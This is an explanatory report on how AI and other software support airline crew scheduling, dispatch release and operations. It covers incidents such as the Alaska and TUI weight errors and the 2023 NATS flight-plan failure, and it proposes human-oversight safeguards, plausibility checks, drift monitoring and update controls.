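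Good software can also help crews by granting more of their preferences and finding legal swaps that a scheduler would miss. When two rosters cost the same, it could reduce fatigue by choosing the one with fewer night duties.

Airlines argue that strict limits make efficient scheduling more important. Sam reports that they estimate the revised Indian rules could require around 25% more pilots. IndiGo's figures suggest a smaller effect so far. It needed 2,186 captains in October 2025 and 2,280 in February 2026, according to TaxTMI and Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude*. That is a 4% increase, although the schedule had changed and the industry-wide relaxations still applied.

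The buffer of spare crew need not be very large either. IndiGo reportedly raised its buffer from zero in December to 3% in February (Singh (2026), in *DGCA Exemption for IndiGo on 'Pilot Rest Periods' Ends Today*). For its 4,640 pilots, 3% is about 140 people.

### What crews ask for, and what EU law gives them

The Federation of Indian Pilots wants the duty rules applied in full, a system for managing fatigue beyond the legal minimum, and an end to exemptions. It cites six pilot deaths on duty in three years, according to Prokerala's *Pilots' body seeks withdrawal of FDTL dispensations* (2026), though the deaths alone do not show that fatigue was the cause. It has also asked the aviation minister for a staffing assessment of each airline and a safety justification before any further relaxation of the rules (Free Press Journal's *Pilots' Body Opposes DGCA Flight Duty Norms Extension Till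 March*).

These demands concern the regulator's decisions, but crews have similar reasons to question an algorithm's decisions. The international pilots' associations want AI systems to be explainable. In 2024 Britain's Trades Union Congress, a federation of unions from many industries, proposed a law that would give workers a personal explanation and a human review of high-risk AI decisions. Protecting people who report fatigue is less controversial, since the Indian rules already require airlines to keep these reports confidential and not to punish anyone for them.

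In the EU, a scheduling tool can be high-risk AI because of its effect on workers, even if it has no effect on flight safety. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. These rules apply to airlines directly, whereas Article 108 takes effect through aviation law.

An optimiser that considers only hours, licences and location may fall outside this definition. A tool that uses a pilot's sickness record to predict that she is likely to be absent, and so gives her less desirable flights, would almost certainly fall inside it. The airline would have to tell workers and their representatives before using the tool, and assign trained people to oversee it. Workers seriously affected by a decision could demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. These duties start on 2 December 2027.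 EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions made entirely by software. Where it allows them, it generally gives people the right to contest the result before a human.

The AI Act also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, but it treats fatigue as a physical state. An airline may therefore use AI to prevent accidents by detecting tired pilots. If it used the same data to judge pilots' performance, the high-risk rules would apply.

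### Safeguards for a crew scheduler

The legal duty and rest limits, including the weekly and yearly totals, must be hard constraints. As with a recovery plan, a separate program should check the roster against these limits, using the hours people have actually worked. It should do this when the airline publishes the roster and after every change. If a regulator grants an exemption, a named manager should have to enter it with an end date.

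Delays lengthen duties, so the optimiser should plan duties that are shorter than the limits. If 95% of duties on a given pattern of flights end no more than 50 minutes late, the airline can leave a 50-minute buffer before the limit when it schedules them. American airlines must report to the FAA, within 10 days, any duty that exceeds its limit by more than 30 minutes. The number of these reports is a simple measure of whether the buffer is large enough.

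Fatigue needs its own limit, because the pilot on the overnight duty was within every legal limit. An airline could cap the predicted sleepiness score and add rules that don't depend on a model, such as no more than two night duties in a row. The cap has to cover each person's whole roster, since IATA notes that a model may rate a pairing differently once it is combined with others. Crews' fatigue reports can then show which duties are more tiring than the model predicts.

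The airline should base the number of reserve crew on bad days rather than average ones, and prevent the optimiser from assigning them in advance. Only a manager should be able to release them, on the day. Before new duty rules take effect, the airline should build a full roster under them to check whether it has enough pilots. If it doesn't, it can cut flights before it sells the tickets.

A crew member who feels unfit must be able to decline a duty with one call or tap, and the scheduler should call a reserve without challenging the decision. Any fatigue report should go to safety staff, and neither the optimiser nor the person's manager should be able to use it. Absence forecasts require only the number of absences for each base and day. An auditor can check whether people are penalised for reporting fatigue by comparing their later rosters with those of similar colleagues who did not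 report it.

Averages can hide unequal burdens. If 100 pilots have an average of four night duties a month, each of them may have four, or 20 may have twelve while the other 80 have two. Both rosters can cost the same, so an optimiser that minimises cost may produce either one. The Indian draft requires airlines to share tiring duties equally, and a monthly cap for each person would enforce this. An audit should count night duties, early starts and lost days off by base, seniority, age, sex and contract. Some differences will reflect the crew's own bids, but a pilot who is given twelve nights without asking for them should get an explanation and be able to appeal to a person before the next roster comes out.

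## Who should decide whether a flight may depart?

A flight needs more than a rested crew within its duty limits before it can leave. The dispatch release brings all the requirements together. Software now supplies many of the figures used in the release, and if one is wrong, an aircraft can begin its take-off with too little fuel or the wrong take-off speed.

### What the signatures cover

The American release is a short document. *Dispatch release*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists its contents as the aircraft's identification number, the trip number, the airports (including alternates), the type of operation and the minimum fuel. A copy of the rule on CustomsMobile also requires the weather reports to be the latest available when the captain and dispatcher sign.

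By signing, both people declare that they believe the flight is safe, a judgment that covers much more than what is on the form. The table gives the main conditions for a domestic flight. Most come from eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, and the weight figures come from Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

| Item | Condition for departure |
|---|---|
| Route | The required communication and navigation facilities along it are working |
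| Weather | The dispatcher is "thoroughly familiar" with the reports and forecasts for the route |
| Alternates | At least one, unless the forecast shows a cloud ceiling of 2,000 feet or more and 3 miles' visibility from an hour before arrival to an hour after |
| Fuel | Enough to reach the destination, then the most distant alternate, then fly for 45 minutes |
| Weight | An accurate load manifest, with a total below the maximum for that flight |
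| Aircraft | Airworthy, with any broken equipment on an approved list of items it can fly without |
| Crew | Within the duty and rest limits |

The weight is usually the last of these to become final, because passengers and bags keep arriving until shortly before departure. The dispatcher plans with a predicted weight, and the load manifest, which many airlines call the load sheet, gives the actual one. If the manifest arrives after the dispatcher has signed, the pilots may be the only people who compare the two weights.

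### Who has to agree

In the United States, a scheduled flight may not start unless a dispatcher specifically authorises it. eCFR's *Flight Operations* requires the dispatcher to cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate safely, so either of them can keep it on the ground. The dispatcher may let someone else sign the release but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. Software can therefore fill in the form, but it cannot decide whether to dispatch the flight.

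After take-off, the captain is in charge. A dispatcher may then declare an emergency alone only if they cannot reach the pilot, according to an FAA legal interpretation (2010). Dispatchers should therefore resolve any doubts about a plan before departure.

China's rule is very similar to the American one. The transport ministry's 2024 regulation requires a dispatcher's explicit approval and both signatures for scheduled flights. It also forbids the captain from taking off before receiving and verifying the load manifest, whereas the American rule makes the airline responsible for the manifest's accuracy.

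The technical limits differ more. For a three-hour flight with an alternate 40 minutes beyond its destination, the American minimum is 180 + 40 + 45 = 265 minutes of fuel. The Chinese minimum is 180 + 18 + 40 + 30 = 268 minutes, where the 18 is a 10% allowance for the unexpected and the 30 is for holding. The totals are close, although a minute of holding burns less fuel than a minute of cruising. But China lets a domestic flight go without an alternate only if the destination also has more than one usable runway and the airline can monitor the whole flight over an independent communication link. A planning tool set up for American rules could therefore leave out an alternate that a Chinese flight needs.

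Europe relies more on the captain. *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), a paper from IFALDA, the international federation of dispatchers' associations, describes the European rules and Annex 6, the ICAO standard for airline operations. The last two rows of the table are based on this paper.

| Rules | Who must agree to a scheduled departure | Position of the dispatcher |
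|---|---|---|
| United States | Captain and dispatcher | Compulsory |
| China | Captain and dispatcher | Compulsory |
| European Union | Mainly the captain, to whom the airline delegates control | Optional, with training requirements but no EU-wide licence |
| ICAO Annex 6 | Each state has room to decide | Defined duties, with either a licence or state-approved training |

An airline that let a tool release scheduled flights by itself would break American and Chinese law, however accurate the tool was. A European airline has more freedom to automate the planning on the ground, as long as the captain accepts the plan. The captain could then receive a plan that nobody else has checked.

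### Route suggestions at Alaska Airlines

Alaska Airlines has used an AI route tool called Flyways since 2021. Its supplier, Air Space Intelligence, later won the FAA contract for SMART. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes dispatchers at the airline's Seattle centre working with up to five screens each. Flyways combines traffic, weather and wind data, predicts how conditions will change and suggests routes that might be more efficient. The dispatcher can try out other routes and chooses one, which makes Flyways a Level 1B tool on the European scale.

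Bret Peyton, who manages the centre, says it took a while to convince dispatchers that the tool would not "run rogue", but that they were persuaded once they saw the results.

Alaska credits Flyways with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year and tens of thousands of flying hours. These are the airline's own figures, and they are inconsistent. A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour, so cutting 20,000 flying hours should save about 16 million gallons. Even if the hours are a total for the five years since 2021 and the gallons are for a single year, the hours imply about three times the fuel saving that Alaska reports. At 1,500 flights a day, a million gallons a year is less than two gallons per flight, a useful but modest saving.

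Rose gives no savings figure from Air Space Intelligence and no acceptance rate from either company. Phillip Buckendorf, the supplier's chief executive, says dispatchers made decisions from static displays for 10 or 20 years and now make them from "a predictive picture".

That change can affect the fuel load. Suppose a dispatcher accepts a route that is 10 minutes shorter and loads 10 minutes less fuel. If controllers refuse the shortcut after take-off, the aircraft flies the longer route and uses 10 minutes of its 45-minute reserve. The dispatcher should therefore load fuel for the longer route unless the shorter one is reasonably certain. Dispatchers can easily overlook this risk if the tool shows only the expected saving.

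### Two tail strikes in six minutes

Software without AI can also supply a wrong number for a departure. On 26 January 2023, two Alaska Airlines 737s left Seattle for Hawaii at 8:48 and 8:54 a.m., and both scraped their tails on the runway. *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to 'Pull the Plug'*, a Seattle Times report on AviationPros, describes the incidents in detail, drawing on interviews with Peyton and several pilots.

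A software update had introduced a bug into the tool that sends weights to the cockpit. An Alaska captain said the figures were 20,000 to 30,000 pounds too low, for aircraft weighing 150,000 to 170,000 pounds. Flightradar24's *Two Alaska Airlines 737s suffer tail strikes within minutes of each other* puts the error at up to 20,000 pounds. Because the weights were too low, the flight computers calculated too little thrust and too low a speed for lifting the nose. The airline and the pilots' union each analysed the data and found that the aircraft had still climbed away within safety limits.

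Testing had missed the bug because it appeared only when many aircraft used the system at once. The cockpit procedure was also poorly suited to finding it. The first officer reads each figure aloud and the captain confirms it, which ensures that both pilots have the same number but not that the number is right.

Pilots also ask themselves whether the figures look about right. Several crews noticed the error and told dispatch, but 30 of the airline's 727 flights that day took off with wrong data. If ten crews noticed, they caught a quarter of the errors. The captain estimated that the data are accurate 99.8% of the time. At that rate, an airline of Alaska's size would send wrong figures to one or two flights a day, but a single pilot might not see an error for months.

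Peyton provided the check that worked by stopping every Alaska departure in the country after the second tail strike, before anyone knew the cause. Staff then found that the errors disappeared when they turned off the automatic transmission and had crews request the data manually. They checked the calculation itself and lifted the stop after 22 minutes. The permanent repair took about five hours.

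### A title that made adults into children

The error at the British airline TUI was smaller and lasted longer. *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), a bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains that programmers had upgraded the airline's reservation system in a country where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" a woman. The system therefore counted any woman with the title "Miss" as a child and assigned her a standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. Users had tested the upgrade, but nobody had tested how titles affected weights.

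A dispatcher and a systems manager spotted the error on 10 July 2020, on the first flight after the upgrade, but nobody filed a safety report. Staff began changing passengers' titles by hand each day. On 17 July the programmers added an automatic correction, but it could not change the record of a passenger who had already checked in.

The teams making the corrections by hand were off at the weekend. Online check-in for a Tuesday morning flight from Birmingham to Majorca opened early on Monday 20 July, and a programmer was working on the automatic correction that day. As a result, the load sheet listed 38 women as children and understated the aircraft's weight by 1,244 kg. Two other TUI flights left Britain that Tuesday with the same kind of error.

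The Birmingham pilots compared the documents. The flight plan predicted 66,495 kg and 29 children, while the load sheet showed 64,889 kg and 65 children. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had been changing their trips at short notice during the pandemic. Each pilot then independently calculated the take-off settings using the same wrong weight.

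The error had little effect on this flight. The correct take-off speeds were one knot higher than those used, and the pilots had allowed for a tailwind that was not there, which gave them just enough extra thrust. The AAIB concluded that the error had not compromised safety.

At both airlines, people looked at the numbers and missed the error. The TUI case is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because the captain noticed the discrepancy but found a reasonable explanation for it.

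### The dispatchers' case to ICAO

In its paper to the ICAO Assembly in September 2025, IFALDA argued that automation should support the judgement and accountability of qualified dispatchers and must not replace them. This was an information paper, so the Assembly did not have to decide on it.

IFALDA's most concrete concern is workload. In some states, one dispatcher oversees hundreds of flights a day with the help of automated planning. IFALDA lists eleven functions that a dispatcher should perform, from evaluating notices to checking weight and balance. With 300 flights in a ten-hour shift, a dispatcher has two minutes per flight, or about 11 seconds per function, which leaves hardly any time for human judgement, whatever the rules require.

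The paper also argues that current AI cannot fully match people at assessing ambiguous risks, handling situations absent from its training data or being accountable for a decision. It warns of systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and of plausible but false outputs. It recommends a tested human override for every safety-critical dispatch function, training in how AI fails, and data formats that people can still read. It calls the European arrangement a potential single point of failure, because a captain in flight depends on a radio or data link for updates, while a dispatcher has several sources on the ground.

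IFALDA calls the shared American and Canadian model "highly effective", but gives no accident or error rates to compare it with the European model, and European airlines also have a strong safety record. It cites accidents such as Air France 447 without showing that automated dispatch contributed to them. The federation describes itself as a non-labour body, although its members' jobs depend on the outcome. Readers can check the arithmetic behind its workload argument without relying on these other claims.

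Automated checks can catch errors people miss. An American Airlines pilot told the Seattle Times that some pilot will naturally miss a glitch, because "not everyone gets eight hours sleep the night before". A program checks the thousandth load sheet the same way as the first. It also would not pass a load sheet because 65 children seemed plausible, and TUI already had a suitable threshold for such a check. Its ground manual required a new load sheet for any last-minute change above 500 kg, but the pilots were not applying that limit to the difference between the plan and the load sheet.

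This reply supports automatic checking, which is different from automatic release. Software produced both errors, and a person was the first to stop or report each one. A fixed limit would have helped the TUI captain without taking the decision away from him. IFALDA does not object to that kind of automation in its paper.

### Recalculating from different data

TUI's pilots made two independent calculations and got the same wrong answer. A second calculation is useful only if its inputs come from a different source. To check the weight, a separate program could count adults and children from dates of birth, which airlines usually collect for international flights, and take the fuel weight from the aircraft's gauges and the cargo weight from the scales. To check a route, it could calculate the fuel needed with a different performance model and a fresh copy of the wind forecast.

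The same applies to the flight plan that the load sheet is compared with. If TUI's plan had also counted women as children, the two documents would have agreed and no limit would have caught the error.

Two corrections can also combine to cause an error. For a flight from Heathrow in 2019, the airline's system had recorded a consignment of mail twice. The AAIB found that a dispatcher and an automatic message from the cargo company each removed one entry. The load sheet then listed no mail and understated the load by 953 kg. Recalculating the whole load from the cargo actually on board after each correction would have exposed the error.

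### A plausibility limit on one flight

A plausibility limit stops a flight when two figures that should agree are too far apart. For take-off weight, with P as the planned weight and L as the weight on the load sheet, the rule is:

hold the flight if |P − L| > limit

On the TUI flight, the gap was 66,495 − 64,889 = 1,606 kg, more than three times a limit of 500 kg, so the program would have held the flight.

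However, the captain also said such differences were not uncommon. If ordinary gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 600 kg, a 500 kg limit would stop two flights in five, and staff would soon dismiss the warnings without checking them. A looser limit of 5% of the planned weight would rarely stop a normal flight but would miss small errors. The table applies both limits to four British and American cases, assuming the planned weight was right. In the last case, a cargo flight from East Midlands Airport, the crew used the wrong load sheet and the tail struck the runway (AAIB, 2024).

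| Flight | Weight understated by | 500 kg limit | 5% limit (about 3,300 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow, 2019 | 953 kg | Holds it | Misses it |
| TUI, 2020 | 1,244 kg | Holds it | Misses it |
| Alaska, 2023 | About 9,000 to 13,600 kg | Holds it | Holds it |
| East Midlands, 2023 | About 10,000 kg | Holds it | Holds it |

The airline can keep the tight limit if the program first subtracts the changes it can explain, such as passengers who did not turn up. If the unexplained part has a standard deviation of only 150 kg, the 500 kg limit stops about one normal flight in 1,200.

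The explanation for a weight difference between the load sheet and the flight plan must not come from the load sheet, since that is the document being checked. TUI's load sheet showed 36 more children than the plan. At 34 kg each, they account for 1,224 kg of the difference and leave 382 kg, which is below the limit. A program that accepted this explanation would have released the flight, as the captain did.

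A count from dates of birth would have found only 27 children, close to the 29 in the plan. This would have left nearly the whole gap unexplained, so the flight would have waited. After staff corrected the 38 records, the load sheet would have shown 66,133 kg, reducing the gap to 362 kg. That is within the limit, so the flight could have left.

A load sheet that understates the aircraft's weight is more dangerous than one that overstates it, because it leads to too little thrust. An airline that finds the 500 kg limit too strict could raise it for overstated weights and keep it for understated ones. If the gap exceeds 5%, the airline should rebuild the load sheet from the original data, even if someone can explain the gap.

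### No release with a blank field

Missing data can be mistaken for a safe condition. A runway appears open if its closure notice is missing, and the deleted mail at Heathrow made the hold appear empty. As with a failed tower camera, the software must not record missing data as zero. It should not offer a release for signature until every item is present, recent enough and within its limits.

An overall confidence score is a poor substitute. If the score averages the seven items in the release, it can still be 86% when the fuel figure is missing. It is safer to score each item 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails or is missing, then multiply the scores, so that a single 0 makes the product 0 and blocks the release.

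This rule will sometimes delay a safe flight because a data feed has failed. A dispatcher should be able to enter the missing figure from another source, provided they record the source and a second person checks the entry. The override should not let anyone leave the field blank.

### A named person, and the power to stop

The release should name a person who had time to assess it. Suppose a proper check takes 12 minutes and a dispatcher spends half of an eight-hour shift monitoring flights already in the air. The other four hours are enough for 20 releases. An airline that wants 40 must show that automation has shortened the check without weakening it, for example by planting errors in releases and testing whether dispatchers catch them while working at the faster pace. European airlines could voluntarily do the same by naming a dispatcher alongside the captain.

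A signature should apply only to the version that the person saw. If a tool later changes the route, the alternate or the minimum fuel, the software should cancel the approval and show the dispatcher and the captain what changed. Otherwise, the captain may fly a version that the dispatcher never approved.

Any dispatcher or captain should be able to stop a flight without first proving that something is wrong. Commercial pressure can undermine this right. FAA guidance cites a recommendation by US accident investigators that airlines should not suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule. The same principle should apply before departure and to software, because a release screen that displays the cost of a delay beside the "refuse" button puts similar pressure on the dispatcher.

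Some errors affect many flights, so someone on duty also needs the power to stop them all. American and Chinese rules already require an airline to restrict or suspend scheduled operations when it knows of a hazard. Peyton acted before anyone knew what the hazard was, and was justified because two tail strikes six minutes apart were far more likely to have a common cause than to be a coincidence. If a tail strike happens by chance on one take-off in 50,000, and about four Alaska flights leave in an average six minutes, the chance of a second strike in the six minutes after the first is about 1 in 12,500.

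The stop also caused little delay. If the airline's 727 flights were spread evenly over 18 hours, about 15 were due to leave during those 22 minutes, and their average delay was 11 minutes. Peyton said afterwards that every employee at Alaska has the same power to stop the operation. A dispatcher who sees the same odd weight on two flights should be able to use that power without waiting for a manager to call back.

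## What should happen when the AI or its data fails?

An AI system can stop, keep running on wrong data, become less accurate without anyone noticing, or behave differently after an update. A stop is the easiest of these failures to notice, but when flight-planning software stopped at NATS, the British air traffic control provider, the repair took six hours.

### One flight plan stops two systems

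On 28 August 2023, NATS lost the use of the software that turns airlines' flight plans into data for controllers' screens. The software was conventional, but an AI tool with an identical backup could fail in the same way.

A single valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris triggered the failure, according to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). A flight plan describes a route as a list of named points, and over 3,000 points worldwide share an abbreviation with another. The software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan, then reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. It matched this to the DVL in the original plan, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and so placed the flight's exit from British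 airspace long before its entry.

The software shut itself off to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and shut itself off too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | No limit |
| 11:00 | First restrictions start | 360 |
| 12:30 | NATS tightens them | 60 |
| 12:32 | The store of flight data runs out | 60 |
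| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Engineers isolate the faulty message | 60 |
| 13:00 | NATS tightens the restrictions again | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end | No limit |

Restarting the software did not help, because the plan was still first in the queue and stopped the software again each time. Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the failure. But it affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

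### Why an identical backup did not help

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protect against broken hardware. If each computer breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both break down on the same day only once in a million days. A fault in shared software stops both at once, however reliable the computers are:

P(both stop) ≈ P(hardware)² + P(shared fault)

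The software had run for about 1,800 days before this failure. One shared fault in 1,800 days is over 500 times as frequent as the double breakdown in the example, so a third identical computer would have added almost no protection.

Two copies of a neural network make the same errors, and two different networks trained on the same records may share many of theirs. A better backup for a holding-time model is a simple table of standard fuel allowances, which is less accurate but fails for different reasons. The CAA review recommended that NATS reconsider which of its systems need different software in the backup. NATS already uses different backup software for radio and radar but considers it expensive to develop and test.

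The review panel also thought that the software should have set the faulty plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, and that a missing plan could leave a controller with an unidentified aircraft. Both concerns are reasonable, but the designers could have addressed them by having the software set aside one bad plan, alert staff to enter it by hand, and stop only if, say, three plans failed within ten minutes. The software should also never send the backup a plan that has just stopped the main system. The manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have prevented this.

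The original specification covered duplicate names, but the manufacturer missed that part of the logic in the code, and testing did not reveal the omission. The review therefore also asked NATS to re-examine its software assurance.

### Reducing traffic before capacity is lost

NATS had a buffer because its main system stores flight data for the next four hours. But this data starts to go out of date as soon as updates stop, since flights change their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff can enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handles about 800 an hour on a busy day.

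Restrictions have to start well before the buffer runs out, because they cannot hold back an aircraft that has already taken off:

latest start of restrictions = end of buffer − flying time to the affected airspace

For flights that take two hours to reach British airspace, a four-hour buffer leaves two hours to decide on restrictions. NATS published its first restrictions after two hours and thirteen minutes. Its investigation found that some staff had not expected restrictions until towards the end of the four hours. An airline should therefore write the deadline into its procedure, so that nobody has to work it out during a failure.

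When an airline's recovery tool fails, the airline can fall back on the tool's last good plan. If that plan stays usable for 90 minutes and the airline wants to give passengers an hour's notice of cancellations, it should start cancelling flights within 30 minutes, even if engineers expect a quick repair.

Operators also need a deadline for calling for help. NATS followed its procedure and passed the problem through three levels of its own engineers before calling the manufacturer. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site. Once called, the manufacturer found a solution within about 30 minutes, and automatic processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after the call. If NATS had called after one hour and the work had taken the same time, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the stored data ran out.

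Working manually requires trained people as well as equipment. NATS's centre at Prestwick had terminals for manual entry, but its staff had not learned to enter full flight plans. Since skills fade without practice, an airline or control centre should regularly run a busy shift without the tool. The CAA review recommended regular rehearsals involving airlines, airports and NATS. A report on another NATS failure, in December 2014, had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

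It is harder to decide how many spare staff to keep. NATS estimated that manual entry at 80% of the software's capacity would require about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was not justified on safety or cost grounds. The safety argument is convincing, because NATS expects more errors when people enter plans on that scale. The cost argument is less clear. Five years of those salaries would have cost about £54 million, which is less than the cost of the failure. However, the extra staff would have prevented only part of the disruption, and one failure is a poor basis for a forecast.

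NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, while airlines bore about £65 million of the cost. A provider in that position has little financial reason to pay for a better fallback. The review therefore recommended that the CAA strengthen NATS's incentives and consider the effect on capacity as well as safety when choosing which systems to audit.

### When a false position enters the system

Wrong input can be more dangerous than a failure that stops the tools, because they keep producing results that look normal. The best-documented example is interference with satellite navigation, such as GPS. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with fake signals, so the receiver calculates a false position or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns that spoofing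 may take longer to detect.

Reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to IATA (2026). Some of that increase may come from better reporting. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) avoids this problem by using data that aircraft record automatically. GPS losses rose from 28 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56 in 2024, then to a provisional 57 in 2025. The levelling-off is encouraging, but these figures cover only lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

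The area affected by GNSS interference is also changing. *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), by the airline associations IATA and ALTA, reports a significant increase in Latin America and the Caribbean since September 2025. Noëth (2026) reports in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that a disruption on 9 November 2026 affected dozens of aircraft over and around the country. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland but landed on time after changing runway.

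One false position can cause errors in several tools on the ground. Suppose an aircraft is 900 nautical miles from its destination, flying at 450 knots in still air. Spoofing makes its reported position fall gradually further behind its true position, so it appears to fly at 400 knots. After 12 minutes it has flown 90 nautical miles but appears to have flown 80.

| Tool | What it calculates | Possible result |
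|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection | The aircraft is 10 nautical miles behind its true position, twice the usual minimum separation | A missed conflict or a false alert |
| Arrival prediction | 123 minutes to go, instead of 108 | A delay of 15 minutes that doesn't exist |
| Route planning | A headwind of 50 knots | Longer routes or extra fuel for other flights |
| Disruption recovery | The aircraft will miss its next departure | An unnecessary swap of aircraft and crews |

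By the time a manager sees the proposed crew swap, the screen may not show that it depends on a satellite signal. The airline can prevent this by having every tool pass on any warnings along with its output. If the aircraft's position is doubtful, so is its arrival time, and the recovery planner should not change a crew because of it.

Comparing reports from different aircraft isn't a reliable check, because spoofing can affect every aircraft in the area and make them all report the same false headwind. The check needs a different kind of source, such as radar or ground-based radio beacons. Detecting spoofing in the receiver would also help. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a low-cost method that looks for unnatural patterns in signal strength.

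A tool should also continue to treat receiver data as possibly unreliable after an aircraft leaves the affected area. IATA found that receivers often need more than 30 minutes to recover, by which time a jet at 450 knots has flown more than 225 nautical miles.

EASA recommends that air traffic control providers regularly reassess how much traffic they can handle under interference and prepare plans for large-scale events. It also advises airlines to allow for longer approaches and holding when they plan fuel. None of this is mandatory. In the United States, the FAA cannot detect spoofing or interference as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. Officials blamed budget constraints for this. GAO cites interference around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. It made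 nine recommendations in November 2026.

### Attacks on data and suppliers

An attacker can disrupt flights without reaching an aircraft. Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight* lists altered cockpit data and false aircraft locations among the possible effects of an attack. An AI planner is another target, because a small change to its weather or capacity data could affect hundreds of recommendations.

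In January 2023, one corrupted file in the US system for notices to pilots led to a nationwide ground stop and delayed nearly 10,000 flights. The think tank FDD (2026) attributes this to a contractor's error and warns that a deliberate intrusion could do at least as much harm.

Present defences are uneven. Only one of the eight FAA systems that GAO selected for review had a current security assessment, according to ClearanceJobs' *Government watchdog warned more needs to be done with commercial airplane security* (2026). The FAA updated its cybersecurity strategy in March 2026, and GAO reports that it now plans to measure progress towards each objective.

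Suppliers need particular attention because their updates arrive through a trusted route, as did the update that caused Delta's outage. An airline should verify that each update and data file comes unaltered from the named supplier, and give each supplier access only to the systems it needs. These measures do not detect errors in a genuine file, so the tool still has to compare important values with a second source.

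### Detecting a gradual decline

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because conditions may no longer match those it learned from. Engineers call this drift. The holding-time model would drift, for example, if traffic managers began to restrict traffic less.

To detect drift, the airline compares predictions with what happened. Suppose that, when the airline approved the model, its predictions were wrong by an average of 4 minutes, and the daily average varied with a standard deviation of 1 minute. If days are independent, the average over a week varies by 1/√7, or about 0.38 minutes. An alarm at three standard deviations gives:

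threshold = 4 + 3 × 0.38 ≈ 5.1 minutes

A model working normally would exceed the alarm threshold in only about one week in 740. If its error jumped to 6 minutes, the alarm would almost certainly sound within a week or two. But if the error crept up to 4.5 minutes, the alarm would have only a 5% chance of sounding each week, so detection would take about five months on average.

A running total finds small changes sooner. Each day, the airline adds the amount by which the error exceeds 4.25 minutes, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total fall below zero:

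total today = max(0, total yesterday + error today − 4.25)

When the model is working properly, the total keeps returning to zero. If the error is 4.5 minutes, the total grows by about a quarter of a minute a day. An alarm set to sound at a total of 8 would go off after about a month, and would give a false alarm roughly every two years.

The airline should also keep a separate total for flights that held longer than predicted, because too low a prediction is the more dangerous error. It should monitor storm predictions separately too. With about seven storm days a year, it could take years to confirm from results alone that these predictions have become worse. The airline can get an earlier warning by monitoring the inputs, for example by counting flights with traffic or weather outside the range in the training data.

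The airline should decide in advance what each alarm will trigger. A first threshold could send the case to an engineer, and a higher one could hide the predictions and return dispatchers to the standard fuel allowances. Without such a rule, a busy manager may keep a doubtful tool running because turning it off means more work.

### Controlling updates

The wrong take-off weights at Alaska Airlines and TUI both followed software updates, so an airline needs to know exactly what has changed. An AI tool's version number should cover the model's weights, the code, the training data, the settings, the hard constraints and any model from an outside supplier. The airline should also record changes to data feeds, because they can alter the output even if the software stays the same.

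Keeping track of how systems connect is difficult in a large organisation. NATS has about 270 systems and said in its investigation that keeping an up-to-date map of how they fit together was "effectively impossible". NATS classed this as a minor finding. The CAA review classed it as major, with good reason, since engineers who do not know which systems are connected cannot predict what an update will affect.

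A staged release limits the harm from a bad update. The new version first runs in shadow mode, then on a small share of flights, then on all of them. Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a fault that affects more than one flight in 1,000 takes 3,000 flights without a failure. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would reach that number in 60 days at a 5% share, or 15 days at 20%. But a small trial would not have exposed Alaska's bug, which appeared only under heavy use, so the airline should also test the new version above the normal full load.

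Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if that version is still installed and can read the current data. If the new version has stored crew records in a different format, the old one may not be able to open them. The airline should practise a rollback before each major release and name someone on duty who can order it without waiting for a diagnosis.

Not every change justifies a new approval. A sensible division would be:

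| Change | What the airline should do |
|---|---|
| A display correction that does not affect the advice | Record it and test the display |
| Retraining on newer data, for the same task and conditions | Repeat the approval tests, including storm cases, before a staged release |
| New airports, aircraft types or weather conditions | Obtain approval for the wider operating domain |
| A different outside model, such as a new language model | Treat it as a new system |
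| A move from recommending to acting | Repeat the whole safety assessment and obtain new approval |

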